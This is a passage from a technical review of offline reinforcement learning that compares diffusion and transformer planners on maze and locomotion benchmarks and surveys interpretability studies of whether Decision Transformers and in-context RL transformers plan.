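On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for the Decision Transformer. That version discretized the data into bins that each hold an equal share of it. With bins of equal width, the average fell to 72.6. That drop is larger than the gaps between the methods, and it comes almost entirely from one half-cheetah dataset, where the score fell from 95.0 to 40.8. Explicit planning brings little benefit on these tasks, as one would expect for locomotion.

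AntMaze is a better test, but its only reward is at the goal, which made the return-to-go estimates too uninformative to guide the search. Janner and colleagues replaced them with a Q-function that IQL had learned by dynamic programming. With it, the system averaged 84.0 over five mazes, against 63.2 for IQL alone and 11.8 for the Decision Transformer. The search therefore did better than IQL's own policy with the same Q-function, perhaps because it is less sensitive to errors in the Q-function than a policy trained directly on it. The improvement is clear on the medium mazes, where the score rose from about 70 to between 93 and 100. It is less certain on the large mazes, where the standard errors are about 12 points.

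Dynamic programming had already joined the recorded walks when it computed the values, and the beam search used those values to choose between nearby continuations. The result therefore doesn't show that a sequence model can find its way through a maze by stitching walks together on its own.

### Generating a whole trajectory from noise

Janner (2023) writes in a later thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, that accurate sequence models are still limited by the search algorithms around them. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) tried to move the search into the model with Diffuser, introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Diffuser is a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove noise and is used in many image generators.

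Diffuser treats a trajectory as a grid with one column for each time step, containing the state and the action. In training, a program adds random noise ε of strength i to a recorded trajectory τ, and the network learns to estimate that noise:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(noisy τ, i)‖²

To generate a plan, the program starts with a grid of pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time removing a little noise from all columns at once. Janner and colleagues chose this over left-to-right prediction because the correct next step depends on where the trajectory is supposed to end.

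There are two ways to steer the process. To reach a goal, the program overwrites the first state with the agent's current state and the last with the goal after every denoising step, and the network fills in the rest consistently. This is called inpainting, after the technique for restoring missing parts of a picture. To earn rewards, the researchers train a second network, J, to predict a trajectory's return, and shift each denoising step in the direction that raises the prediction:

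next τ ~ Normal(μ + α Σ ∇J(μ), Σ)

Here μ is the denoiser's slightly cleaner version of the trajectory, Σ is the variance of the noise added in that step, and α sets the weight of the reward. The denoiser doesn't use rewards, so the same one can work for many tasks.

Diffuser did very well on tasks with goals. It averaged 119.5 on Maze2D, compared with 100 for the reference expert and 47.0 for IQL. When the goal changed in every episode, Diffuser reached 129.4 without retraining, while a version of IQL adapted to multiple goals fell to 16.9. Diffuser also stacked blocks in requested orders, scoring 45.6 out of 100 where CQL scored 0. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, it averaged 77.5, slightly below the Trajectory Transformer.

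The maze scores do not establish stitching, because most start and goal pairs in the D4RL mazes already occur together in some recorded trajectory, as Ghugare and colleagues found. But Diffuser must use more than a memorized route to one place, since it can change goals without retraining. It can do this because it receives the goal as a constraint on the whole trajectory.

### Whether denoising is planning

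A diffusion planner forms plans and acts on them, so it meets two of the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set. Whether it meets the third, evaluation, is disputed. When the program steers by reward, a separate network, J, evaluates the plans, and a handwritten formula passes J's output to the denoiser. When it steers toward a goal, the denoiser only makes the trajectory look more like recorded ones that connect the two fixed ends, and nothing compares the merits of different routes.

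Goal-directed denoising arguably includes a form of evaluation, since a route that leads into a wall before the goal will look implausible and later denoising steps will change it. It is therefore reasonable to call the process a search for a feasible plan. But the standard is resemblance to the data, so the process does not choose a better plan over a worse one.

The distribution that reward guidance approximates makes this clearer:

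p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(total reward of τ)

This has the same form as the Bayes formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy, and the same weakness when outcomes depend on luck. In Paster and colleagues' gambling game, a sixth of the recorded episodes are large bets that win 5 points. Their weight is e⁵/6, or about 24.7, while the safe payments together weigh e/3, or about 0.9. A planner that sampled exactly from this distribution would make the large bet about 95% of the time, losing an average of 5 points per bet. The mazes and locomotion tasks are nearly deterministic, so this problem wouldn't appear there.

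Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as an ordinary model of the environment inside MPPI, a standard optimizer that tries many random variations of an action sequence. The combination did no better than random behavior. They conclude that Diffuser works because modeling and planning are coupled, not because it forecasts better. The result suggests that the denoiser simulates arbitrary actions poorly. It doesn't show that the denoiser compares alternatives, since a network that had only learned to produce typical trajectories would fail in the same way.

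Extra computation also made little difference on a walker task, the one case examined in detail. Diffuser performed almost as well when it reused its previous plan and ran a tenth of the usual denoising steps, possibly because walking doesn't need much deliberation.

### Sampling many plans and picking one

The division of labor is clearer in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, for which Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models. Their best design generates multiple plans from the current state, a separate critic network estimates the return of each, and a program picks the plan with the highest estimate. Another network then works out the action that leads to the next state in the plan. The design mostly does without guidance, which did worse on the maze tasks, though a form of it did slightly better in a simulated kitchen.

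The averages below cover the four medium and large AntMaze datasets. The scores come from different papers, so small differences mean little.

| System | How it chooses | Dynamic programming | AntMaze average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | target return | no | 0.0 |
| Diffuser | return gradient | no | 13.3 |
| IQL | learned policy, no plan | yes | 57.1 |
| Trajectory Transformer with IQL's values | beam search | yes | 80.0 |
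| Best design of Lu and colleagues | best of several samples | no | 83.2 |

The last row is surprising because its critic learns from recorded returns, as Monte Carlo methods do, yet the system matches the one that uses IQL's values. So AntMaze can be solved without dynamic programming, which is further reason not to treat the Decision Transformer's scores of zero there as proof that learning from whole outcomes cannot work.

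This kind of selection works only if the generator already produces good plans fairly often. Lu and colleagues suggest that it beats guidance when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories, which is true of the maze data but not the kitchen data. With such trajectories, the system resembles filtered behavior cloning applied to generated futures, because it imitates the data and then keeps the best imitation. They also found that diffusion policies, which generate a single action without a plan, did better than all the planners on locomotion, while the planners did better in the mazes and the kitchen.

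### Why generating locally can join trajectories

Janner and colleagues reported that Diffuser could stitch. They trained it on trajectories that only ran in straight lines, and it produced V-shaped ones by switching lines where two crossed. They attributed this to its convolutional network, which computes each part of its output from a small window of the input. In a single denoising step, each state therefore depends only on its neighbors in time. This lets the network generate a trajectory that is plausible over every short stretch, even if the whole trajectory never occurred in the training data.

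In the robot's world, a window of two states is enough to combine parts of different recordings. "Dock, corridor" and "corridor, office" both occur in the recordings, so a generator that checks only pairs will accept "dock, corridor, office". A generator that checks three states at once will reject it if no robot from the dock ever made a delivery. Information still spreads beyond one window, because each denoising step passes it to the next neighbors. If the program fixes the last state as the office, the corridor state adjusts first, and earlier states adjust in later steps. This loosely resembles how dynamic programming passes values backward, but denoising passes on information about which states are plausible, not how valuable they are.

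Clark and Shkurti (2025), in *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Composition in Diffusion Planning?*, tested this explanation and concluded that stitching depends on both the locality just described and shift equivariance. Shift equivariance means that moving a stretch of trajectory to an earlier or later time step moves the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. Without it, the network can fail to use a corner at step 100 because that corner came at step 300 in every recording.

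Clark and Shkurti were surprised to find that Diffuser's network had neither property. It is a U-Net, which repeatedly compresses the sequence and then expands it. After compression, even a small window covers much of the trajectory. They measured how strongly the middle state's update depended on each of the other states and found that, in the early denoising steps, even states at both ends of the trajectory influenced it. They built an alternative, Eq-Net, from plain convolutions without compression.

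Their main test was a grid with obstacles, in which 252 shortest routes lead from one corner to the opposite one. The training data contained 42 of them. The U-Net only ever reproduced those 42. Eq-Net generated many new ones, and varying the size of its windows gave an unusually clean comparison, because the rest of the design stayed the same:

| Eq-Net windows | New routes in 800 samples | Samples that avoided the obstacles |
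|---|---|---|
| Large | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 59 | 99% |
| Small | 158 | 54% |

Locality evidently drives the recombination. With very small windows, the network combined pieces freely but often badly. Even the medium setting is local only in a loose sense, since each state could draw on about 150 others on either side, in a trajectory of about 500.

In a second experiment, the planner had to connect 11 pairs of start and goal points that no training trajectory connected in that order. Eq-Net succeeded in 83.3% of attempts. Adding each state's position in the sequence to its input, which removes shift equivariance, reduced success to about 11%. The ordinary U-Net never succeeded. After training on trajectories randomly shifted in time, which teaches approximate shift equivariance, it succeeded occasionally, on only one of the 11 pairs.

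More data can replace the special architecture. In a simpler task, moving between ten points in varying orders, the U-Net began to produce new combinations once it had about 2,500 training examples, and its effective window appeared to shrink. Many robot datasets are smaller than that. All of these experiments used simple two-dimensional navigation, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other tasks.

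### Local and global information on a robot arm

O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025), in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, reached a similar conclusion with a seven-jointed robot arm and flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. They recorded movements that together formed a cross, each running from one end to the one opposite. At test time the arm had to move between ends that no recording connected, which meant turning at the center.

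The experiment compared two networks and two ways of supplying the start and the goal. Inpainting supplies them only as the first and last states of the plan, while direct conditioning gives them to every state in the plan as an extra input. The error below is the distance between the ends of the generated plan and the requested start and goal.

| Network | Inpainting | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|
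| U-Net | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | 0.30 | 1.73 |

Direct conditioning was several times worse for both networks. A network that always knows both ends can learn to recall the complete recording with those ends, but no such recording exists when the combination is new. The Decision Transformer's target return is also global information available at every decision, so the result may help to explain why that model stitches poorly, though the experiment did not test this.

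The network worked only when the recordings contained random noise in the arm's commands, independent for each joint. Without noise the error was 0.81, and with the same noise in every joint it was 1.62. The researchers think independent noise breaks up the fixed patterns that tie a stretch of movement to what originally followed it. They measured error only at the ends of the plan, so a low error doesn't guarantee that the arm could follow the middle.

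O'Mahoney and colleagues treat the U-Net as a local network, but Clark and Shkurti found that it isn't local. The difference in data may explain why the U-Net worked anyway. The arm's recordings came from 10,000 parallel simulations, well above the number at which the U-Net began to stitch in the navigation task. The training data also included half-length trajectories, which may have kept the network from tying each movement to a fixed position.

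Locality is not always an advantage. Lu and colleagues found that a transformer beat a U-Net on eight of nine D4RL tasks, and that the transformer attended strongly to distant parts of the plan. Clark and Shkurti point out that D4RL hardly requires stitching. When the data already contain suitable whole trajectories, a network that can reproduce them gains little from recombining their parts.

### Plans longer than any recording

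Compositional planners enforce locality by training a diffusion model on short pieces of trajectory and running several copies at once to produce a long trajectory. *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (Lee and Choi, 2025) instead prepares the data, joining short recorded segments into longer training trajectories.

The best-known compositional planner is CompDiffuser, which Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, designed. It divides a long plan into K overlapping chunks, τ₁ to τ_K, and assumes that each depends only on the chunks beside it:

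p(plan) ∝ p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) · p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) · … · p(τ_K | τ_K₋₁, goal)

One network denoises all the chunks. At every step, its input includes the still-noisy edges of the neighboring chunks, so it can make the chunks fit together as it denoises them. After the last step, a program blends the overlaps into a single path.

On OGBench, each recorded trajectory covered at most four blocks of a maze, and the tests required traveling up to 30. Success rates in percent were:

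| Agent and maze | Goal-conditioned cloning | HIQL | GSC | CompDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 45 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Ant, large | 3 | 67 | 66 | 86 |
| Ant, giant | 0 | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 31 | 70 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant | 0 | 12 | 5 | 67 |

HIQL is a dynamic-programming method that sets intermediate goals, and GSC is an earlier planner that also joins chunks. CompDiffuser also solved every task in the ball mazes that Ghugare and colleagues built to require stitching. Even with their data augmentation, the Decision Transformer had success rates between 35% and 65% in these mazes.

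This is the strongest evidence in this group that a system trained only to imitate short recordings can find long new routes. However, CompDiffuser's plans for the ant and the humanoid were simple, consisting only of a path of horizontal positions, and a separate network controlled the limbs. When CompDiffuser also planned the ant's joint positions and velocities, its success rate in the giant maze fell from 65% to 28%.

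Much of the success also came from a program that requested a new plan when the agent strayed too far from its path. Without it, the ant's success rate in the giant maze was 27%. The number of chunks, which determines roughly how long the route can be, also had to be chosen. For the point agent in the giant maze, between 7 and 12 chunks worked about equally well.

### Objections to the way chunks are joined

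Two papers from 2026 argue that the joining step is unsound. Each shares at least one author with the CompDiffuser paper.

Each step of an ordinary diffusion model moves the sample toward higher probability by following the slope of a single function, the log-probability of the whole trajectory. CompDiffuser combines the chunks' predictions where they overlap, either by averaging them or by letting one overwrite the other. Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026) show in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* that the combined steps generally do not follow the slope of any function, so the process doesn't sample from any valid distribution over whole trajectories.

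Two numbers are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose one chunk pulls x toward half of y, and another pulls y toward x. The combined step is

F(x, y) = (y/2 − x, x − y)

If F were the gradient of some function, the effect of y on the first component would equal the effect of x on the second. Here the two effects are ½ and 1, so no such function exists. In CompDiffuser the mismatch arises because each chunk adapts to its edges, but the chunk's interior has no corresponding effect on the edges.

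Their remedy defines one quantity for the entire plan, the total disagreement between each chunk and what the network predicts from its edges:

E(plan) = Σₖ ‖chunkₖ − prediction from the edges of chunkₖ‖² / 2σ²

Here σ depends on the noise level. Following the slope of E restores the missing pull on the edges. In one giant-maze example, the corrected planner's route settled after about a fifth of the denoising process, compared with about 70% for CompDiffuser. The correction also raised success rates and added little time.

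*Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical consequence. Suppose a route can pass an obstacle on the left, at −1, or on the right, at +1. If one chunk goes left and its neighbor goes right, their average is 0, which runs into the obstacle. The risk grows with the number of chunks. If the sides of nine chunks were independent, all eight neighboring pairs would agree only about 0.4% of the time. In practice the chunks influence one another, so agreement declines more slowly as chunks are added, but the decline is still steep in the paper's toy example.

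In the ant's giant maze, only 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided passing through walls, depending on the task. CompDiffuser doesn't predict the consequences of its routes and reject bad ones, so it doesn't discard the plans that pass through walls. Its success rate of 65% depends on replanning.

Lee and colleagues add a test of plausibility. As the network generates a plan, a program adds noise to the current estimate and has the network remove it. If the result differs a lot from the original, the plan probably lies between two valid routes, and the program pushes it toward one the network can reconstruct. The program also penalizes disagreement where parts of the plan overlap. This produced more feasible plans and higher success rates without retraining the network. The added step evaluates the plan by how typical each part looks, not by how good the outcome would be.

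Others return to explicit search. *CDGS*, a planner that both 2026 papers use for comparison, generates many candidates during denoising and repeatedly discards the less plausible ones, which takes much longer. *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning* (2025) adds a search over whole plans to a diffusion planner. It reports large gains on tasks much longer than those in the training data, but the search requires a lot of computation. In entirely new environments, the planner can still produce plans that the robot's body cannot carry out, because the search can only choose among the network's proposals.

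## What probes and interventions find inside offline-RL transformers

Looking inside the networks could close some of the gaps in the behavioral evidence, but few researchers have done this for return-conditioned transformers. The most direct evidence comes from two small networks that Joseph Bloom and collaborators trained on grid worlds and described in blog posts in 2023. Both appear to follow rules triggered by the target return and by what the agent sees or remembers. Researchers found the computation that most resembles planning in a different kind of transformer, which learned from examples of optimal actions instead of returns.

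### A one-layer Decision Transformer among moving obstacles

For *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) chose the simplest task they thought would work. An agent in a small walled grid has to reach a green goal square while obstacles move at random. It can turn left, turn right or step forward. It earns up to 1 point for reaching the goal, and the reward shrinks the longer it takes. If it walks into a wall or an obstacle, it loses 1 point and the episode ends. The recordings came from an agent still learning the task by trial and error, so they include many levels of skill.

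The version that performed most reliably had a single layer, with two attention heads and a small feedforward network (MLP). An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another. The network receives only the current target return and the agent's current view, so it has no memory. Its behavior changed with the target:

| Target return | Walls | Obstacles | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
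| −1 | avoids | does not avoid | avoids |
| 0 | avoids | avoids | avoids |
| 0.9 | avoids | avoids | enters |

Control was poor between these values. With a target of 0.3, for example, the agent earned about 0.8. Bloom first attributed this to the random obstacles, which make it hard to arrive after an exact number of steps. A commenter objected that the agent could still get the number right on average. Bloom agreed that this might be true with unlimited data, but suggested that the recordings contained too few episodes with low positive returns. The feedforward network that Emmons and colleagues trained on the walker had the same limitation, since it achieved only returns that were common in its data.

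To trace the behavior to its causes, the researchers removed most of the nonlinear steps from the network. Its preference for stepping forward over turning right then splits into a sum:

score(forward) − score(right) = view and time step + head 0 + head 1 + MLP

The view's direct contribution depends mainly on whether a wall is directly ahead. A wall there adds −3.17 to the sum, compared with 0.27 for an empty square, 0.14 for an obstacle and 1.42 for the goal. These contributions alone would steer the agent away from walls and toward the goal, but would not stop it from hitting an obstacle.

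That obstacle avoidance comes from head 1. When the square ahead is empty, this head draws on the return token, which raises the score for stepping forward if the target return is positive. When something is in the way, the head draws on the view instead, which removes the return token's boost and lowers the score further. The MLP amplifies the effect.

The researchers checked this account with ablations, in which they replaced a component's output with its average value:

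- Without head 1, an agent with a target of 0.9 walked into obstacles.
- Without head 0, an agent with a target of −1 entered the goal from above.
- Without the MLP, an agent with a target of −1 headed into the goal from the left.

In the last two results, the network relies on different components to avoid the goal square from different directions. If it avoided the goal because it predicted a reward there, we might expect one component to matter in both cases. Bloom and Colognese describe what it learned as three-part associations between a target return, a feature of the view and an action. These associations are rules triggered by context, and the analysis gives no evidence that the network represents a sequence of moves.

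Some of the rules also reflect an arbitrary choice of input format. The researchers represented each type of object by a number, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so the input value for an obstacle was three quarters of the value for the goal. Early versions of the network avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, until Bloom made the last step of each episode appear more often in training. In the comments, Bloom reported that a better input format gave mostly similar results.

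One commenter was surprised that single components accounted for whole behaviors. Bloom replied that there was no strong reason to expect this in larger models. Another asked whether the agent with a target of −1 was just the successful agent with a bias toward turning left. Bloom said it was not, because the two differ in what they avoid. A third had trained a similar model on a mixture of a competent agent's moves and random ones. With a target of 1, the model chose the competent agent's moves, and with a target of 0, it chose evenly among all moves. These results roughly match what the Bayes formula predicts for a selective imitator.

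Bloom calls the work a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. Some of the network's behavior remains unexplained, such as its tendency to circle the grid clockwise. The researchers also chose training settings that would make the network easy to interpret. The task is a weak test for planning because an agent can avoid randomly moving obstacles by reacting to the square ahead, and the network's single layer leaves little room for anything more elaborate.

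### An instruction carried to a later choice

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (Bloom, 2023) introduced Bloom's next network, MemoryDT. It has three layers and takes up to nine time steps as input, so it can use information that is no longer in view. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, which serves as its instruction. It then walks down a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and earns a reward for going to the object that matches the instruction. The task has four versions because the instruction and the layout each have two possible values.

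MemoryDT was trained on 24,000 episodes from an agent that had mastered the task. For two thirds of them, Bloom made the agent's choices much more random, which added mistakes and some recoveries. With a target return of about 0.9, MemoryDT walks forward four times, turns toward the matching object and goes to it, but with a target of 0 it goes to the other object.

Bloom built an interface that lets a person move the agent while seeing the network's action preferences. It showed that the network makes only one real decision, at the junction. If the person turns the agent the wrong way there, the network usually still favors walking forward, toward the object that gives no reward. A planner with a high target return would turn around. But the training data may not determine what the network should do at that point, because a detour takes time and puts the original target slightly out of reach.

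When the instruction is a key and the key is on the left, a network with a high target is unsure at the junction. If it follows its most probable actions, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right once more and collects the reward. The information it needs is evidently already available, because with a target of 0 in the same situation, the network turns toward the wrong object 88% of the time. So although the extra turns look like a plan to gather missing information, they may be a habit copied from the recorded agent. Bloom had not yet compared the network's behavior with the agent's, and offered no mechanism.

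Bloom also used activation patching, which copies activations from a run with one input into a run with another. When Bloom changed the instruction in the first view, patching showed that information about the instruction moved directly from that view to the view at the junction, where the network chooses its turn. When Bloom patched the return tokens, the MLP in one layer accounted for 87% of the effect of changing the target return, but the output of the next MLP accounted for none of it, and Bloom suspected a mistake.

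The instruction's path shows that the network uses memory, which it could do without look-ahead. The two objects at the junction are visible from the start, so the network could in principle choose its turn four steps early. Training a probe on activations from the first step to predict the later turn would test this, but neither post about MemoryDT reports such a probe. The agent would also gain little from deciding early, since its first four moves are the same in every version of the task.

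### Decoys that reverse the decision

For the second post, Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, studied how the network represents the instruction. It receives each view as a sum of learned vectors, one for every object or color at every position:

O = sum of f(x, y, c), over every object or color c visible at position (x, y)

A key directly to the agent's left and a key farther ahead therefore have separate vectors, and nothing in the input marks either as the instruction. The researchers compared the vectors for all keys and balls and found that some formed groups. One group covers the positions where the instruction appears as the agent moves and turns. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The main direction in this group separated keys from balls wherever they appeared. The network had apparently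 learned a general "instruction is a key" direction, with "instruction is a ball" pointing the opposite way.

If the network really uses this direction, it should be possible to fool it. Suppose the instruction is a key. The researchers left it in place and added two balls to the first view, at positions where the instruction appears from other viewpoints. The training data contain no such view. They then measured the preference at the junction, D = score(left) − score(right), and calculated how much of the effect of really switching the instruction the decoys reproduced:

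share = (D with decoys − D original) / (D with instruction switched − D original)

Most results were between 0.8 and 0.9, and the best was 0.92. Single decoys were less predictable. In one case, a key at one position had a share of 0.43, while a key at the other had only 0.03. The decoys also worked on a second network with a slightly different architecture that Bloom and Bailey had trained on the same data.

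They then changed the activation along the instruction direction without using decoys. The preference for left or right changed in much the same way, which is good evidence that the decoys worked through this direction. This is also the strongest causal result for any return-conditioned model in this section. It shows that the network represents something the agent saw earlier and uses it to choose a turn, but not that the network represents a future action or that action's outcome.

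The agent roughly follows a simple rule with three inputs: the instruction, the layout and whether the target is high or low. With a high target, it turns left if the object on the left matches the instruction and right otherwise. With a low target, it does the opposite. A table with eight lines could store this rule. The network does not follow it perfectly. Reversing the instruction direction failed to reverse the choice when the target was high and the key was on the left, which appears to be the layout in which the agent sometimes looks back. Bloom and Bailey could not explain this exception because they had not worked out how later layers combine the three inputs.

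### Language pretraining and the use of context

Other studies examine what information a Decision Transformer uses, without testing for plans. One line of work began with *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022), which took transformers pretrained on text and continued training them as Decision Transformers on Atari games and D4RL's simulated robots. On nine D4RL datasets, a network pretrained on Wikipedia averaged 78.3 and the larger GPT-2 averaged 80.1, compared with 74.7 for a Decision Transformer without language pretraining. The Wikipedia network was the same size as that Decision Transformer and trained about four to five times as fast.

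The gains from language pretraining are weak evidence that the language models brought a general ability to reason ahead. They are modest, and the comparison is somewhat uneven because Reid and colleagues stopped training their own networks early and took the Decision Transformer's D4RL scores from the original paper. Pretraining on images gave an average score of only 3.7. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests a more basic explanation. It pretrains a Decision Transformer on sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. Those probabilities are chosen at random and are unrelated to the later task. If such sequences help, as the title reports, the benefit of pretraining doesn't depend on knowledge of language or of the world.

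Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, looked inside the networks. One experiment gave them only the current time step, both in training and in use. The scores with 20 steps and with one were:

| Task | GPT-2, 20 steps | GPT-2, 1 step | Random initial weights, 20 steps | Random initial weights, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 | 83.7 | 67.7 | −0.2 |
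| Half-cheetah | 48.4 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 49.0 |
| Walker | 71.2 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 69.1 |

Without context, GPT-2 also learned faster than the randomly initialized network. Takagi concludes that language pretraining supplies something like contextual information, which the network can use even when it sees no history. Two further experiments seem to support this. All but one of the pretrained blocks, when inserted alone into an otherwise random network, made it learn faster. In most of GPT-2's blocks, the average distance attention reaches back hardly changed during the new training.

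A simpler explanation for the results in the table is that pretrained weights may just make training more reliable. On two of the three tasks, neither the history nor the pretraining made much difference. The outlier is the random network's score of −0.2 on the hopper, which may be from a failed training run, since Takagi used only one random seed. The earlier D4RL comparisons also showed that networks that see only the current step can do well on these tasks.

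Takagi also estimated how much information the activations contained about the network's inputs and about the recorded action. The language-pretrained network performed as well as or better than the randomly initialized one, but its activations contained less of this information. The measurement covers only actions up to the current step, so it cannot detect a representation of later actions. Takagi traced part of the image-pretrained network's failure to its training updates, which were so large that a standard cap on their size removed much of the information in them.

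### The geometry of state embeddings

*Toward Explainable Offline RL* (Guiducci, Rizzo and Dimitri, 2025) examines the Elastic Decision Transformer, the variant that adjusts the length of its history at test time. It compares the standard model with two versions that have an extra training objective, in which a small network learns to match the output of another network whose random weights never change. Exploring agents often use this prediction error to measure novelty, but here it only adds a term to the loss. One version calculates that term from the state embeddings, and the other from the transformer's output.

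The researchers then measured three properties of the state embeddings: how widely they spread, how long the vectors are and how similar their directions are. For each of four simulated robots, they report the property that correlates most strongly with performance. Higher scores went with lower similarity for the walker (r = −0.95) but with higher similarity for the hopper (r = 0.66). They conclude that the extra objective shapes the embeddings in ways that suit each task.

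This conclusion rests on correlations calculated from only three points each, one for each version of the model. With so few points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.95 about a fifth of the time, and the researchers chose the strongest of three correlations for each robot. They also report significant differences between the versions' embeddings, but that doesn't show that the differences affect performance. *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations in Decision Transformers* (2025) presents essentially the same analysis, so it isn't independent support.

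Even a solid correlation would not show whether the transformer plans, because the state embeddings come from the layer that converts the current state into a vector, before the transformer has processed anything. They cannot contain a plan that the transformer forms later. Guiducci and colleagues leave the transformer's outputs to future work, and they did not alter any activations to test the effect on behavior.

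Searches of preprints up to late 2026 found no study that tests a return-conditioned model for multi-step plans. Researchers are using probes and similar tools on related models. *Progress Probes* (2026) trains linear probes on a robot policy that follows written instructions, to monitor it as it runs. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) breaks an agent's activations into simpler features and compares them with the agent's current choice of shape and bucket, and with patterns that depend on the current rule. *DT-JEPA* (2026), judging by its title, trains a decision model to predict future representations. Such a model may be a better place to look for plans than the standard Decision Transformer, whose training loss covers only actions.

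### Transformers that learn a new task from their context

Another family of transformers learns from recorded data to handle tasks that did not occur in training. Their weights stay fixed at test time, and everything they learn about the new task comes from the recorded experience in their input, or context. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. There are two well-known ways to train such a network:

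- Algorithm Distillation uses the full learning histories of other agents. To predict the next action well, the network has to reproduce the way those agents improved.
- A Decision-Pretrained Transformer gets a set of recorded steps from an unfamiliar task and a query state, and learns to predict the optimal action in that state.

Neither method needs a target return. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) is part of the theory on what such networks can compute, but a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't establish what a trained network does. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) investigated this question directly in three-layer Decision-Pretrained Transformers.

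The experiments used two kinds of task: an open five-by-five grid with a reward at an unknown location, and a maze shaped like a binary tree, with 127 states in seven levels and a reward at the end of one branch. In the maze, the agent can stay, go back toward the root, or take the left or right branch. Each new task represents its states with a fresh set of random vectors, so the network can't recognize places from training and has to infer the structure from the context. The context contains a mostly random walk through the environment, followed by the query state. Each step of the walk is one memory token, consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward.

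The behavior looks like planning. In the grid, the agent came close to the maximum return after seeing the reward just once in its context. It did much better than Q-learning agents trained on the same recorded steps until they stopped improving. When the recorded walk took a long detour to the reward, the agent found the shortest route in more than 60% of tests, often through squares it had never seen. Random choices would have found it in 2%. Earlier researchers had inferred from similar behavior that networks trained to learn new tasks use a form of model-based planning.

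### Tests for values and for paths

Fang and Rajan first tested whether the network computes the value of its current state, as Q-learning would. With d as the number of moves to the reward and γ as the discount, that value is

V(s) = γ^d

In the grid, a linear probe could decode this value accurately from the query token, but it was even more accurate for a version of V in which d is the straight-line distance. That version is wrong for choosing actions because the agent can't move diagonally. The probe was probably detecting the agent's position relative to the reward.

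In the tree maze, probes could read the value well only within two or three steps of the reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, a state six moves away has a value of 0.004, which is too close to zero to guide the agent, even if a probe reads it accurately. With γ = 0.8, the value is 0.26, which would be useful, but the probe then accounted for at most 53% of the variation.

The researchers next looked for path planning, which should require information about the states between the current state and the reward. They measured how strongly each memory token influenced the choice and found that tokens near the query state and near the reward mattered, while those in between had little effect. When they blocked the query token from attending to any memory of a given intermediate state, the network still chose correctly in both environments. They concluded that the network uses neither value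 learning nor planning with a model, the two standard strategies.

### A compass in the grid and a marked path in the tree

In the grid, the network seems to do something like reading a compass:

1. It uses the recorded steps to assign every state a position on a map.
2. It calculates the direction from the current position to the reward.
3. It takes a step in that direction.

Probes could decode the position and the direction from the second layer. Blocking attention to memories near the query state or the reward hurt performance only when it was done in that layer, which suggests that the network compares the positions of the query state and the reward there. This comparison also explains the shortcuts, since a direction on a map can lead through squares the agent has never visited. The network represents no sequence of moves, so its strategy is not planning in the sense Bush and colleagues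 define. The strategy works because the grid is open, and would presumably fail if a wall blocked the direct path.

An agent in the tree maze can't navigate by the direction of the reward, because the way to a nearby branch may lead back through the root. The optimal action is to go back toward the root in all but six of the maze's 127 states. Those six lie on the path from the root to the reward, and they are the only states where the agent has to choose left or right. Fang and Rajan propose that the network marks the memory tokens that belong to this path. In their account, the network then checks whether any marked token contains the query state. If one does, the network reads the correct branch from that token, and otherwise it heads back toward the root.

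Several results support this account. The network made the same choice when its last layer could use only the memory tokens containing the query state. Its choice also stayed the same when the researchers allowed only tokens on the path, including tokens that recorded a step in the wrong direction. Performance fell when the network could use only tokens off the path. Probes could read from a token both whether it lay on the path and which action would reverse the step it recorded. From layer to layer, the probes' accuracy improved first for tokens close to the reward and for those farthest from it, and later for those in the middle. We would expect this if the network joins steps together, working outward from the reward.

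Whether this counts as planning depends partly on which computation is considered part of the decision. Fang and Rajan define decision time as the computation in the query token, which only looks up a stored result. But the memory tokens produce that result during the same run of the network, from experience of a maze that is new to the network. Blocking the query token's attention to intermediate states does not stop the memory tokens from exchanging information about those states. The experiment therefore rules out a search that starts when the query arrives, but not one already carried out in the memory tokens.

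If the proposed account is right, the network finds a route to the reward by stitching recorded steps together, and its choice depends on that route. That goes well beyond what researchers have demonstrated inside a Decision Transformer. Finding the route satisfies much of Bush and colleagues' first condition, forming a plan, and some causal evidence supports the third, that the plan influences action. The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker because a tree has only one direct route between any two states, so the network never has to compare a good route with a worse one.

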